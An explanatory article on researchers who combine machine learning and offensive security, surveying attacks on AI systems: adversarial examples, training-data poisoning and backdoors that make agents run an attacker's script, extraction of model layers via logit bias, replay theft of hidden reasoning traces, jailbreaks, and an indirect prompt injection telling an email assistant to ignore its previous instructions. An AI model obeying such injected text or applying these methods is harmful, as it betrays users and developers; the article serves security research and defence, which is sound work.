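# Researchers who combine machine learning and offensive security

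## Attacks on AI systems and the two professions that study them

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning models and defences against them. Offensive security is the practice of finding weaknesses in computer systems by attacking them with permission. People usually learn the two separately, the first in research groups and the second in security firms and contests. But an AI product is a statistical model inside a good deal of ordinary software, and an attacker may exploit either. A hybrid researcher is someone who can both run machine-learning experiments and attack real computer systems.

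*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, puts the research literature at more than 11,000 papers between 2021 and July 2024.

### What a model is

A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a set of numbers called weights, or parameters. Lohn (2020), in *Hacking AI*, a primer for policymakers, says that models have anywhere from a few parameters to hundreds of billions. GPT-3, an older OpenAI language model, has about 175 billion, according to HiddenLayer, a company that sells security for AI. A training procedure runs the model on examples, called training data, and gradually adjusts the weights so that the outputs fit the examples better. The model picks up patterns in the data whether or not its developers want them. If most of the wolves in a photo collection stand in snow, a model trained on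 those photos can learn to treat snow as evidence of a wolf.

Training adjusts a model's billions of weights using a gradient, which shows how much the model's error would rise or fall if each weight increased slightly. An attacker can keep the weights fixed and calculate the gradient for the input instead. For a photograph, this gradient shows whether brightening each pixel would push the model towards a wrong answer. The attacker needs a copy of the weights to calculate it exactly.

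The language models behind chatbots produce text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for how well each token in its vocabulary would come next. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. For example, if there are three candidate tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 percent. The software usually picks the next token at random according to these probabilities, which is one reason the same question can get different answers.

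Most outsiders do not see a model's weights or logits. They reach the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another and get replies. Researchers call an attack "white-box" if the attacker has full knowledge of the model and "black-box" if the attacker can only send queries. There are many levels of access between the two, depending partly on the API, since a reply that includes probabilities reveals more about the model than a reply with only text.

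### The main attacks

An adversarial example is an input altered, often slightly, to make a model give a wrong output. Lohn made one from a photograph of Healy Hall, a building at Georgetown University. A common image-recognition model labelled the original a castle with 85.8 percent confidence. After a series of changes that a person would struggle to see, it labelled the altered image a triceratops with 99.9 percent confidence. The method searches all images within a fixed distance of the original for the one where the score of a wrong label most exceeds the score of the right one, using the gradient to make the search fast.

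Data poisoning happens before anyone uses the model. The attacker tampers with training data to change how the trained model behaves. Lohn's example is an antivirus program that relies on machine learning. The attacker releases a harmless program that closely resembles the planned malware, waits for the antivirus model to train on it as safe, and then releases the malware. Large language models are more exposed because developers collect so much of their training data from the web. Some publishers distribute a dataset as a list of web addresses, and Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content.

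Model extraction means querying a model to recover its parameters or build a copy that behaves like it. For example, a firm could subscribe to a rival's translation service, send it a million sentences and train its own model on the translations. The copy is useful in itself, and it also gives the attacker a white-box model for developing attacks. Adversarial examples built against a copy often work against the original.

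Language models can also leak their training data, because they memorise some of it. If an attacker types the opening words of a page that contains somebody's contact details, the model may continue with the real telephone number. Researchers have extracted fragments of *New York Times* articles by prompting language models with a single sentence.

Prompt injection places instructions in text that an AI system reads so that the system acts for the attacker. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple example. An office assistant summarises a user's email, and a scammer sends a message with hidden text that tells the assistant to ignore its previous instructions and show the user a malicious link. This is indirect prompt injection because the instructions arrive in content the assistant processes, such as an email, web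 page or file, and the user never typed them.

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse, for instance by asking it to play a character who never says no. Vassilev and colleagues describe a jailbreak in which the user draws the forbidden word as a picture made of keyboard characters. This got past chatbots that refused the word in plain English.

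### What each profession trains people to do

Machine-learning researchers learn to treat an attack as an experiment. They start with a hypothesis, for example that a new training method makes a model harder to fool. They hold everything else constant, run the same attack on the old and new models with thousands of inputs, and report how often each one is fooled. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) describes the usual standard, which counts a network as robust if it still classifies a certain percentage of altered test inputs correctly. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) want accuracy plotted as a curve against the strength of the attack. The model that does better on clean inputs may be the first to fail as the distortion grows.

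The research training also teaches people to distrust good results. A defence that withstands a well-known attack may fail against an adaptive attack, which is designed to beat the particular defence being tested. Tramèr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to bypass 13 published defences.

Penetration testers start from the whole system. A penetration test is a paid, time-limited and authorised attack on a client's systems, ending in a report. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* divides it into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. During planning, the testers and client agree on the rules, and the client approves the test in writing. During discovery, the testers map machines, services and software versions and compare them with databases of known flaws. A successful attack often gives them only a little more access, which they use to explore further.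 If they cannot exploit one flaw, they try another. In most tests, they look for combinations of flaws that together give more access than any single flaw would, such as a forgotten account and a file with careless permissions. They need to find only one working path, and clients do not expect them to report what share of attempts failed.

These habits can lead a competent researcher and a competent penetration tester to opposite conclusions from the same numbers. Suppose a defence cuts the success rate of a prompt injection from 40 percent to 3 percent. The researcher can publish this as a large improvement, but a penetration tester who can send a hundred emails, each with an independent 3 percent chance of success, still gets in with probability 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95 percent.

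A tester can just as easily make the opposite mistake and treat one harmful reply from a chatbot as a reproducible flaw. One reply doesn't show how often it will recur, and if the same prompt draws no harmful reply next week, that is poor evidence that a fix worked. Bullwinkel and colleagues write, from their own work at Microsoft, that traditional security flaws are usually reproducible and explainable, and their severity is easy to judge, but when a prompt has drawn harmful output once, it is unclear why it did and how likely it is to do so again.

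An AI red team attacks its own organisation's or a client's AI systems to find weaknesses. The chipmaker NVIDIA divides its AI red team's work along similar lines. It matches offensive security specialists to reconnaissance and technical flaws, machine-learning researchers to flaws in the model, and responsible AI specialists to harm and abuse.

### How the fields met

Spam filtering first brought machine learning and security researchers together. Early filters gave each word a weight, high for words typical of spam and low for words typical of legitimate mail, and added up the weights. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, followed soon after by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to a message could get it past such a filter. A spammer could misspell the words with the highest weights, or add words typical of legitimate mail, and keep the text readable. Poisoning attacks followed,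 in 2006 against software that generated signatures for computer worms and in 2008 against spam filters.

Many researchers then hoped that more complex, nonlinear models would be safer. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov tested a detector of malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive attack succeeded on only 0.025 percent of the files. They guessed that the model's nonlinearity protected it, but they had, in effect, used an attack suited to linear models. Biggio and colleagues designed an attack for nonlinear models that follows the gradient, and Šrndić and Laskov later used it to show that such detectors were vulnerable.

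Szegedy and colleagues, who worked on deep learning, also found adversarial examples at about the same time. They wanted to know what image-recognition networks pay attention to, so they looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network label it differently. They expected the background or the object's shape to change, but the changes were almost invisible. The result, published in 2013 and 2014, drew the wider machine-learning community to the subject. Biggio and Roli complain that the newcomers rediscovered much that security researchers already knew. Biggio has a stake in who came first, but Vassilev and colleagues also treat the two discoveries as independent.

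Companies took up this work later. Microsoft formed its AI red team in 2018 from its existing red teams, and at first the team looked for traditional security flaws and ways to evade older kinds of models. Language models changed the team's work. The programmer Simon Willison named prompt injection in September 2022, ChatGPT appeared that November, and Microsoft released an AI-powered Bing Chat in February 2023. Soon there were products that connected language models to email, databases and other tools. By October 2024, Microsoft's team had tested more than 100 products.

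Penetration testers already knew a similar attack to prompt injection, called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field meant for, say, a surname, and a poorly written program runs them. Vassilev and colleagues trace both attacks to the same kind of flaw, a failure to keep instructions and data apart. A programmer can prevent SQL injection by passing the surname to the database separately from the command, but a language model takes in everything as one stream of text. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise assuming that a model given untrusted input may produce any output.

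Since an attacker can write a prompt injection in plain English, some practitioners doubt that the mathematics of adversarial examples matters much outside research. Apruzzese and colleagues made this case in 2022 in "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients". They looked at 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, found 100 that seemed built to fool it, and saw only simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring. Microsoft's team reports much the same from its own operations. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) extends the point to network intrusion detection, where there is no firm evidence that a real attacker has used gradients.

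This is decent evidence about common attacks but weaker evidence about rare, skilled ones. The phishing sample included only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so it would have left out any page that fooled the detector completely, as a good gradient attack aims to do. Attackers can also use gradients against models available only through an API, by computing them on a model with public weights and trying the result on the closed one.

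### Three jobs called "AI red teamer"

The phrase "red teaming" dates back to the Cold War, according to TechTarget's *What is AI red teaming?*, and long meant playing the adversary. "AI red teaming" has become so vague that two people with the same job title may share almost no skills.

Some AI red teamers treat attacking AI systems as a security problem. They try to copy the model, corrupt its data, or use prompt injection to make a chatbot reveal one customer's records to another.

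Others test models for harmful content and may not act as attackers. To check an image generator for gender bias, Microsoft's team wrote prompts that didn't specify gender, such as one about a secretary and a boss, then generated 50 images for each prompt and labelled the people by hand. In another project, the testers wrote to a chatbot as a user in distress and worked with psychologists on guidelines for judging its replies. Such work often produces a proportion, as in a machine-learning experiment, and somebody has to decide what counts as harm.

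A third group uses AI to attack ordinary software. The model is their tool, and the target may contain no AI whatsoever.

Stephens, in *AI Red Teaming Explained by AI Red Teamers*, would reserve the term "AI red teaming" for attacks on applications with AI built in. Stephens runs an offensive security consultancy that does this work. But Microsoft's team also counts content testing as red teaming. Feffer and Sinha (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed recent cases and the research literature and found no agreed meaning for the term. They warn that offering red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". Somebody reading a job advertisement or a CV can learn little from the job title, and more by asking what the person attacked and what counted as a finding.

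HiddenLayer also counts attempts to steal model weights from a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable AI models) as AI red teaming. The weights are files on a server. The team tries to steal them by breaking into the network, deceiving employees or getting into the building, so a penetration tester who knows no machine learning could do most of the work.

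## Working out which skills an attack project needs

Most steps in an attack on an AI system draw mainly on either machine learning or offensive security, so a project rarely needs both throughout. Somebody planning a project can list the steps, what each one has to produce, and what a person would need to know to produce it. It also helps to ask who would notice if a step had gone wrong, because a mistake can look like a finding.

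Bullwinkel and colleagues on Microsoft's AI red team break down each operation with a template that records the system, the person they are imitating (perhaps a scammer or an ordinary user), the methods, the weakness that let the attack succeed, and the impact. They advise starting from the impact and working backwards, because this is more likely to turn up flaws that matter outside the test. They also ask what the model can do. Larger models can often read base64, a way of writing data as ordinary letters and digits, so an attacker can hide instructions in it. A small model may not be able to read it, so testing it for this attack would probably waste time.

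The template has no entry for skills, so the planner has to add one. The examples below include skills entries for model extraction, data poisoning and prompt injection.

### Extracting the last layer of a model

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models through the company's public API. Nobody had extracted precise internal information from a commercial language model this way before. OpenAI and Google have since changed their APIs, so the attack no longer works, but it is a clear example of a project with a step that requires mathematics.

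A language model turns a prompt *p* into a list of *h* numbers, called the hidden state and written *g(p)*. The last layer turns the hidden state into logits, one for each of the *l* tokens in the vocabulary, by multiplying it by a table of weights *W* with *l* rows and *h* columns:

logits = *W* · *g(p)*

The hidden size *h* is much smaller than *l*. In one version of Meta's LLaMA, for example, *h* is 4,096 and *l* is 32,000. The model computes 32,000 scores from only 4,096 numbers, so the scores can't all vary independently.

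Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of three tokens and a hidden size of two. The first two logits equal the two hidden numbers, and the third logit is their sum. Two prompts give the logits (2, 1, 3) and (0, 4, 4). A third prompt gives (6, −1, 5), which is three times the first response minus the second. Every further response will also be a combination of the first two, because all possible responses lie on one plane. An outsider who sees only logits can therefore find the hidden size by counting how many responses arrive before new ones become combinations of old ones.

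The same holds for a real model. If the attacker puts the responses to *n* prompts side by side in a matrix *Q*, then *Q* = *W* · *H*, where the columns of *H* are the hidden states. *Q* has at most *h* linearly independent columns, so once the attacker has sent more than *h* prompts, some of the responses are weighted sums of the others.

Because of rounding errors, no response is an exact mixture of the rest, so the simple count fails. The researchers therefore computed the singular values of *Q*, which measure how much the responses spread along each of a set of perpendicular directions, ordered from largest to smallest. The first *h* values are large and the rest contain only rounding error, so the biggest relative drop from one value to the next marks the hidden size. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden size of 2,048, the method found 2,047.

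The attack estimated the number of dimensions to within one on five of the six open models tested. On GPT-2 Small it found 757, while the published number is 768. Someone who only knew how to run the code would have taken the difference for an error, but the researchers investigated and found that the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

The calculation that gives the singular values also gives the last layer, up to an unknown *h*-by-*h* matrix. More queries would not determine this matrix, because a change to the last layer can be offset in the earlier layers without affecting any output.

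All this assumes that the attacker can see the logits, but no commercial API returned them. OpenAI's API returned the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens. Its logit bias option also let customers add up to 100 to the logits of chosen tokens, for instance to make the model use a certain word. A large bias can push almost any token into the top five, so that the API returns its log probability.

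Suppose *R* is the likeliest token and *i* is an unlikely one. The attacker adds a bias *B* to token *i* and reads the two log probabilities, *y*ᵢ and *y*_R. To turn logits into log probabilities, the software subtracts the same amount from every token, so this amount cancels when the attacker takes the difference. The original logits *z* then satisfy

*z*ᵢ − *z*_R = *y*ᵢ − *y*_R − *B*

For example, with a bias of 20 and log probabilities of −0.1 and −2.4, the original gap was 2.3 − 20, or −17.7. One query compares four tokens with *R*. The attacker can skip most of the vocabulary and measure slightly more than *h* tokens on slightly more than *h* prompts. For a hidden size *h* of 2,048, this takes roughly a million queries, which cost little.

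The researchers extracted the whole last layer of OpenAI's ada model for $4 and of babbage for $12, and found that the models' hidden sizes were 1,024 and 2,048. For a version of GPT-3.5, they spent about $200 to find the hidden size and estimated that extracting the whole layer would cost $2,000, but they did not extract it.

OpenAI had approved the work in advance. It confirmed that the sizes were right and asked the researchers not to publish the sizes of the GPT-3.5 models. The researchers deleted the data from the attack and told other companies that might be vulnerable. They suggested several fixes, such as replacing logit bias with a list of forbidden tokens, or refusing requests that use logit bias and log probabilities together, which makes the attack cost about ten times as much.

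The matrix argument is a machine-learning step, though the linear algebra is no harder than what a second-year student learns. Getting logits out of the API takes some algebra and a penetration tester's habit of reading the documentation and asking what someone could learn by misusing a feature. Permission and disclosure are routine in offensive security, but a machine-learning researcher who has only attacked models on a university cluster may never have had to ask anyone for permission.

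### What extraction research has found since

The 2024 fixes made the attack more expensive but did not remove all the information it relied on. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) uses the same geometry to recover hidden prompts, the instructions that a company places before a user's text. According to the paper, OpenAI's API still offers logit bias and the log probability of the most likely token. An attacker can repeatedly halve the range of possible biases to find the smallest one that makes the model choose a given token, then use it to calculate that token's original log probability.

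*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) gives a theoretical result that covers more than the last layer. It proves that an attacker with access to logits can efficiently learn a close copy of a model's behaviour if a large table of the model's logits has a similar low-dimensional structure. "Efficiently" here means that the number of queries grows as a polynomial in the size of the problem, which could still be far too many to pay for.

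The 2024 method recovers only differences between logits, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. In *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, Chen and Gong (2026) recovered that shared amount from the effects of rounding. A computer stores numbers to a limited precision, and the gaps between the numbers it can store get wider as the numbers get larger. In the common 32-bit format, the gap doubles at 32.

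Chen and Gong give an example with two tokens whose logits are either 30 and 28 or 29.875 and 27.875. Both pairs give the same probabilities. Chen and Gong then add biases that should put the second token ahead by a tiny margin. In the first case the sums reach 32, where the gaps between representable numbers are wider and rounding removes the margin, so the tokens tie. In the second case the sums stay just below 32, where the gaps are small enough to keep the margin, so the second token wins. With a series of such queries, an attacker who knows the rough range of the logits can recover two of them exactly from at most 52 one-token replies.

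The adaptive version of the attack worked on all 128 test inputs in each of three widely used programs for running language models. The experiments used an open model, not a company's live service, and the results depend on the software doing its arithmetic in a particular order. Subtracting the largest logit before adding the bias suppresses the leak. Finding this flaw takes someone who understands both the algebra and how serving software adds numbers, because trying prompts would not reveal it.

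Another recent extraction attack needed hardly any mathematics. Reasoning models write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. These traces are valuable to a competitor who wants to train a copy of the model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hide them. To avoid storing the traces, the companies sent them to the customer as encrypted blocks, which the customer's software sent back with the next request. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, found that the providers accepted blocks from other conversations and other customers, and often from other models. The researchers gave a strong model's block to a weaker model from the same company and got the weaker model to write out the contents.

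The attack worked without breaking the encryption, because the APIs checked that a block was genuine but not that it belonged to the conversation. Security specialists call exploiting this kind of gap a replay attack, and a penetration tester would look for it in any web application that gives users an encrypted token to send back later. One of the proposed fixes is to tie each block to its user and conversation so that it fails anywhere else, which is also standard security engineering.

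The researchers needed machine learning skills to show that the recovered text was real, since the weaker model could have made up something plausible. They had no original to compare it with, so on 120 programming problems they compared its length with the number of reasoning tokens the API reported. The two were usually close. This is good evidence that the weaker model was not summarising, but it can't show that every word is right.

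The flaw also exposed people who had published logs of their AI sessions. Panfilov and colleagues decoded 315,320 blocks from public logs and found 62 API keys and 33 passwords in real users' sessions. Another researcher, Green, had told the providers in May 2026 that the blocks could be replayed. According to Green, the providers acknowledged no security implications. After Panfilov and colleagues also reported the flaw, the attacks no longer worked for them.

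In *EchoCoT*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2026) also got models to repeat hidden reasoning, by exploiting the points between calls to outside tools. They tested this on open models, where they could see the true trace. They counted a success only if the output was within 10 percent of the true trace's length and at least 90 percent of the tokens matched exactly. By that standard, they succeeded up to 66.4 percent of the time, and up to 80 percent when they reused the same attack on new datasets.

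A competitor may not need the real reasoning trace. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) describes models that take a question, an answer and perhaps a short summary, and generate detailed reasoning that could lead to that answer. A second model trained on this invented reasoning still learns to reason better. Panfilov and colleagues cite an experiment of this kind in which a small model scored 76.0 percent on a mathematics test, compared with 68.4 percent when it trained on answers alone. So of two teams trying to copy a rival's reasoning ability, one could need people who can find a replay flaw, while the other needs people who can train models.

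### Poisoning a training set

For a poisoning attack to work, the attacker has to get bad data into a training set, and a model has to learn the wrong thing from it. In hundreds of papers, researchers studied the learning and assumed that the attacker could get the data in. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues examined whether an attacker could do so.

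Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, so an attacker can buy expired domains on the list and serve any image to people who download the dataset later. Researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets and checked what the expired ones would cost. For $60 a year or less, they could have controlled at least 0.01 percent of the images in each dataset, or about 40,000 of the roughly 400 million images in LAION-400M.

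They then bought six domains from each dataset to see whether anyone was still downloading the images. Their server received about 15 million requests a month, many of them from ordinary web crawlers. To filter these out, they counted an internet address as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90 percent of that dataset's images on their domains and if at least half of its requests to their server were for that dataset. This left more than 800 downloads over six months that they could have poisoned. They served no images, and they found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack before.

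A penetration tester could have done nearly all of the work up to this point. But controlling 0.01 percent of a dataset matters only if it can change a model, and testing that took 16 high-end graphics processors and someone who could train an image model from scratch. The researchers replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025 percent, in their own copy of LAION-400M. After training on that copy, the model gave a chosen image the attacker's label in 60 percent of trials. Attacks meant to make a safety filter reject a chosen image worked more than 90 percent of the time.

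They also worked out how to poison Wikipedia without buying anything. Editors usually revert vandalism quickly, but Wikipedia publishes snapshots for others to download, and it copies the articles in a predictable order. An attacker could edit an article just before it was copied, and the edit would stay in the snapshot even after editors removed it from the site. The researchers made no edits themselves, but estimated from past edits that this could poison 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia's articles. The estimate ignores bans and limits on editing.

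The defence against the expired domains also needs both professions. A dataset's maintainer can publish a hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does, and downloaders can discard any image that doesn't match. Six of the ten datasets adopted this. But the check also rejects harmless images, because websites often resize and re-encode their pictures. In one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million images were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The check would stop the attack but discard more than half of the available images, and a machine-learning researcher is needed to judge whether a model would still perform well enough without them.

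The 2023 work left open how much bad data it would take to poison a large language model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied this at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They wanted to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Each poisoned document had ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish. A model with the backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared in its input, and then produce gibberish.

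The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data. They measured gibberish by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. One hundred documents were not enough, but with 250 the backdoor worked at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens.

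Earlier researchers had usually assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the data, which would make larger training sets harder to poison. This experiment is strong evidence against that assumption, at least for a simple backdoor. The work was also very different from penetration testing, because nobody on the team had to get a document into somebody else's dataset. The listed contributions were designing and running experiments, analysing the results, writing and advising.

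Getting text into a training set may still be the harder part for a real attacker. In its own account of the study, Anthropic says this is the main limit on attackers, much more than the number of documents they can add. Someone who could guarantee that one web page would be included could make that page longer.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), unlike Souly and colleagues, tested whether a backdoor would survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, they trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's script.

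The trigger could be ordinary text, such as a file path containing a certain company's name. With this trigger, the largest model produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of the test prompts, compared with 10.5 percent when the trigger was a rare string of symbols. Models trained without poison never produced the command, and poisoned models almost never did so without the trigger. The researchers counted one success in 32 attempts, as a penetration tester would, because a deployed agent would encounter the trigger many times.

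A poison rate of 0.1 percent is 100 million tokens, far more than the roughly 420,000 tokens in the earlier study's 250 documents. But the attack still worked some of the time at 0.0005 percent, or about 500,000 tokens. So an attacker might need only a similar amount of text for a much more dangerous behaviour, though the attack was less reliable at that rate.

Most of the project was machine learning, since the team had to build and run every stage of training, but some of the design came from security. The model learns a fixed web address, so the attacker can change the script there at any time without modifying the model again. The file-path trigger comes from the victim's own computer, so the attacker doesn't have to get any text in front of the agent.

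### Chaining prompt injections

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a test in which Microsoft's team stole private user data from an AI product. The testers first used prompts in a language that was rare in the model's training data to discover internal functions that the product could call. They then used indirect prompt injection to make the model write a script that called those functions. Finally, they ran the script, which sent the data out. They wrote all the prompts by hand.

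A penetration tester would recognise the plan and know what to look for in the list of functions and how data might leave the system. Nobody on the team had to train a model or calculate a gradient. Choosing the language did take some knowledge of machine learning, because a model's safety training may work less well in languages that are rare in its training data, but a good tester can learn this in an afternoon.

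The project needed no machine-learning researcher if its aim was to show that the data could be stolen, because one successful run proves that. But if the product's developers then change the model and ask whether the attack still works, the project needs someone who can decide how many times to run the attack and how many variations to try.

The operation also shows why the team tests whole products. The testers got in through the model, but the internal functions they could call and the user data they could steal were in the ordinary software, so testing either part alone would not have revealed the full attack.

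### Whether real attackers compute gradients

Microsoft's team called one of its lessons "You don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system." Gradient methods take a lot of computing power, and the team found that basic techniques often work just as well. In one test, an AI model that accepts text and images usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities but often complied when the testers put the request in an image. The testers needed an image editor and a reasonable guess that the safety training had covered images less well than text.

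In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) examined phishing pages and also searched a public database of AI incidents, where they found none that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They also studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both teams relied only on their knowledge of the subject.

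Real defences often make gradients less useful too. Facebook's spam filter has several layers, each mixing machine learning with other techniques. The first layers are meant to stop attacks at scale, such as sending large numbers of test messages. Results are delayed, so a spammer can't easily tell which change helped. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* likewise argues that outsiders can't freely query network intrusion detectors, and that an attacker can't change one feature of the network traffic without disturbing others.

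Still, an incident database contains only the incidents that people noticed and understood. Apruzzese and colleagues end their presentation by asking whether real attackers compute gradients, and they answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)." Their case against how researchers measure attacks is stronger. Of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, 88 were about adversarial machine learning. Only three of these gave a cost in money, and none counted the human work. An attacker may well prefer guessing to a gradient attack that saves 500 queries but takes a specialist two weeks to set up.

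Gradients are a way to search faster. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) uses them to decide which parts of a file to change. The paper also covers an attacker without gradients, who would run much the same search but pick changes at random and keep the best. How much gradients help depends on how many attempts the attacker can make.

The slogan is also only about gradients, not mathematics in general. The 2024 extraction attack and the attack on rounding didn't compute gradients of their targets, but the first required linear algebra and the second required a close knowledge of computer arithmetic. People who quote the slogan to argue that an AI red team can do without mathematicians are applying it too broadly.

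Simple methods are usually enough when the attacker needs only one success and can see whether an attempt has worked. Prompt injection often meets both conditions, as do many jailbreaks. It also helps if the attacker can change the input freely. A phishing page with a stretched logo can still fool somebody, but guessing works much less well when an altered photograph has to look untouched.

Attackers need mathematics to infer something the system never displays, such as a model's hidden size, from thousands of replies. Researchers also need it to support general claims. Souly and colleagues could not have arrived at their figure of 250 poisoned documents by poisoning only one model. Similarly, a few failed attempts by a clever tester are weak evidence that a company's detector withstands small changes to a file. Someone has to search for the worst case, and gradients are often the best way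 to do it.

For most projects, then, it makes sense to try the simple attack first and bring in a specialist for the steps that need one. The table divides up the projects in this section. "Both" means that a step needs one person with both skills or two people working together.

| Project | Step | Main skill |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting a layer | Inferring the hidden size and weights from logits | Machine learning |
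| | Getting logits out of a restricted API | Both |
| | Obtaining permission and disclosing the flaw | Offensive security |
| Stealing reasoning traces | Spotting that encrypted blocks work in the wrong conversation | Offensive security |
| | Checking that the recovered text is genuine | Machine learning |
| Poisoning | Getting control of data that others will download | Offensive security |
| | Measuring how much bad data changes a model | Machine learning |
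| | Designing a backdoor that is useful after deployment | Both |
| Chained prompt injection | Mapping internal functions and getting data out | Offensive security |
| | Making the model write the script | Offensive security, with some knowledge of models |
| | Testing whether a fix works | Both |

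## Entering from machine-learning research

Researchers usually learn the machine-learning steps in these projects in a university research group, most often during a doctorate. A student joins a group, reproduces a known attack, breaks a published defence, attacks a deployed system, and reports the flaw to whoever runs it. Few careers follow this order exactly, but it is sensible because only the early steps have known answers.

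### Choosing a supervisor and a group

Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote the 2024 extraction attack and the work on poisoning datasets through expired domains, has documented this training in unusual detail. Carlini earned a bachelor's degree in computer science and mathematics at Berkeley in 2013 and a doctorate there in 2018. David Wagner was a mentor during both degrees, according to the acknowledgments in Carlini's dissertation, *Evaluation and Design of Robust Neural Network Defenses* (2018).

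Carlini's early papers were about software security, not machine learning. Carlini and Wagner reviewed 100 browser extensions for *An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture* (2012) and found 70 vulnerabilities in 40 of them. In *ROP is Still Dangerous* (2014), they broke two defences against return-oriented programming, in which an attacker strings together fragments of a program's own code to make it do something else. Carlini, Barresi and colleagues (2015), in *Control-Flow Bending*, tested control-flow integrity, a defence that limits where a running program can jump, and found gaps even in the strictest version that still lets programs work. They also argued that the usual metrics didn't show how well such defences worked, and Carlini soon made the same complaint about machine learning.

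Carlini (2022), in *Reflecting on “Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks”*, recalls spending the first half of the doctorate "getting really good at writing attack papers". A year before finishing the 2017 paper named in that title, its authors were security researchers who knew little about machine learning. Carlini, the best-known researcher to come through the academic route, therefore trained in attacks before machine learning. Somebody who starts in machine learning has to get practice at attacks some other way.

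Florian Tramèr worked on copying models through prediction APIs in 2016, took a doctorate at Stanford, and now leads a group at ETH Zurich.

A group's recent papers can show an applicant whether anyone there has broken another group's defence or reported a flaw to a company. Applicants can also ask who gives day-to-day help. In *The Adversarial Mind*, a 2025 Cognitive Revolution interview, the host counted 21 papers from 2024 with Carlini's name on them. Carlini replied that perhaps three had involved running the experiments personally. On many of the others, Carlini's role was to attend weekly meetings, direct experiments and help with the writing.

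Students can also find collaborators outside their own group. In *How to win a best paper award*, Carlini (2026) recommends solving part of a problem before emailing researchers about it. After a talk by the cryptographer Adi Shamir, Carlini asked whether the work would extend in a certain direction, spent the next 12 hours on a partial solution and sent it over. It became a joint paper, which won an award in 2025.

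A good research group teaches a student which problems are worth working on. A first-author paper is the usual evidence that the student has learned this, but an interviewer will learn more by asking which experiments the student ran and which ideas they dropped.

### Reproducing a known attack

An undefended image classifier makes a good first target, because attacking one is cheap and the student knows what the result should be. The simplest method, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step. If *x* is the image, *L* is the model's error on it and ε is the most that any pixel may change, the altered image is

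*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓ*L*)

The attack uses only the sign of the gradient ∇ₓ*L*, so every pixel moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the error. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.03, a pixel at 0.40 becomes 0.43 or 0.37. Projected gradient descent repeats this with smaller steps and pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value.

Ten attack steps can be enough against an undefended model, but Carlini suggests running 1,000 in case the attack needs longer than expected. He says this takes a minute or two on a model of reasonable size.

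This exercise mostly teaches students to doubt their own code. If a model keeps giving the right answer under attack, the defence may be strong or the attack may be broken. A student can find out which by removing the limit on how much the pixels may change. The attack should then succeed every time, so a success rate of 90 percent means something is wrong with it. A student has learned this step when someone else can run the student's code and get the published success rate, and when the student can explain any difference.

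### Breaking a published defence

In 2017 Anish Athalye, a researcher at MIT, emailed Carlini to ask for an attack on a defence. Athalye was preparing a paper on the defence for ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Carlini broke it, and the two realised that the same attack would work on other defences. With Wagner, they turned to the papers ICLR had just accepted.

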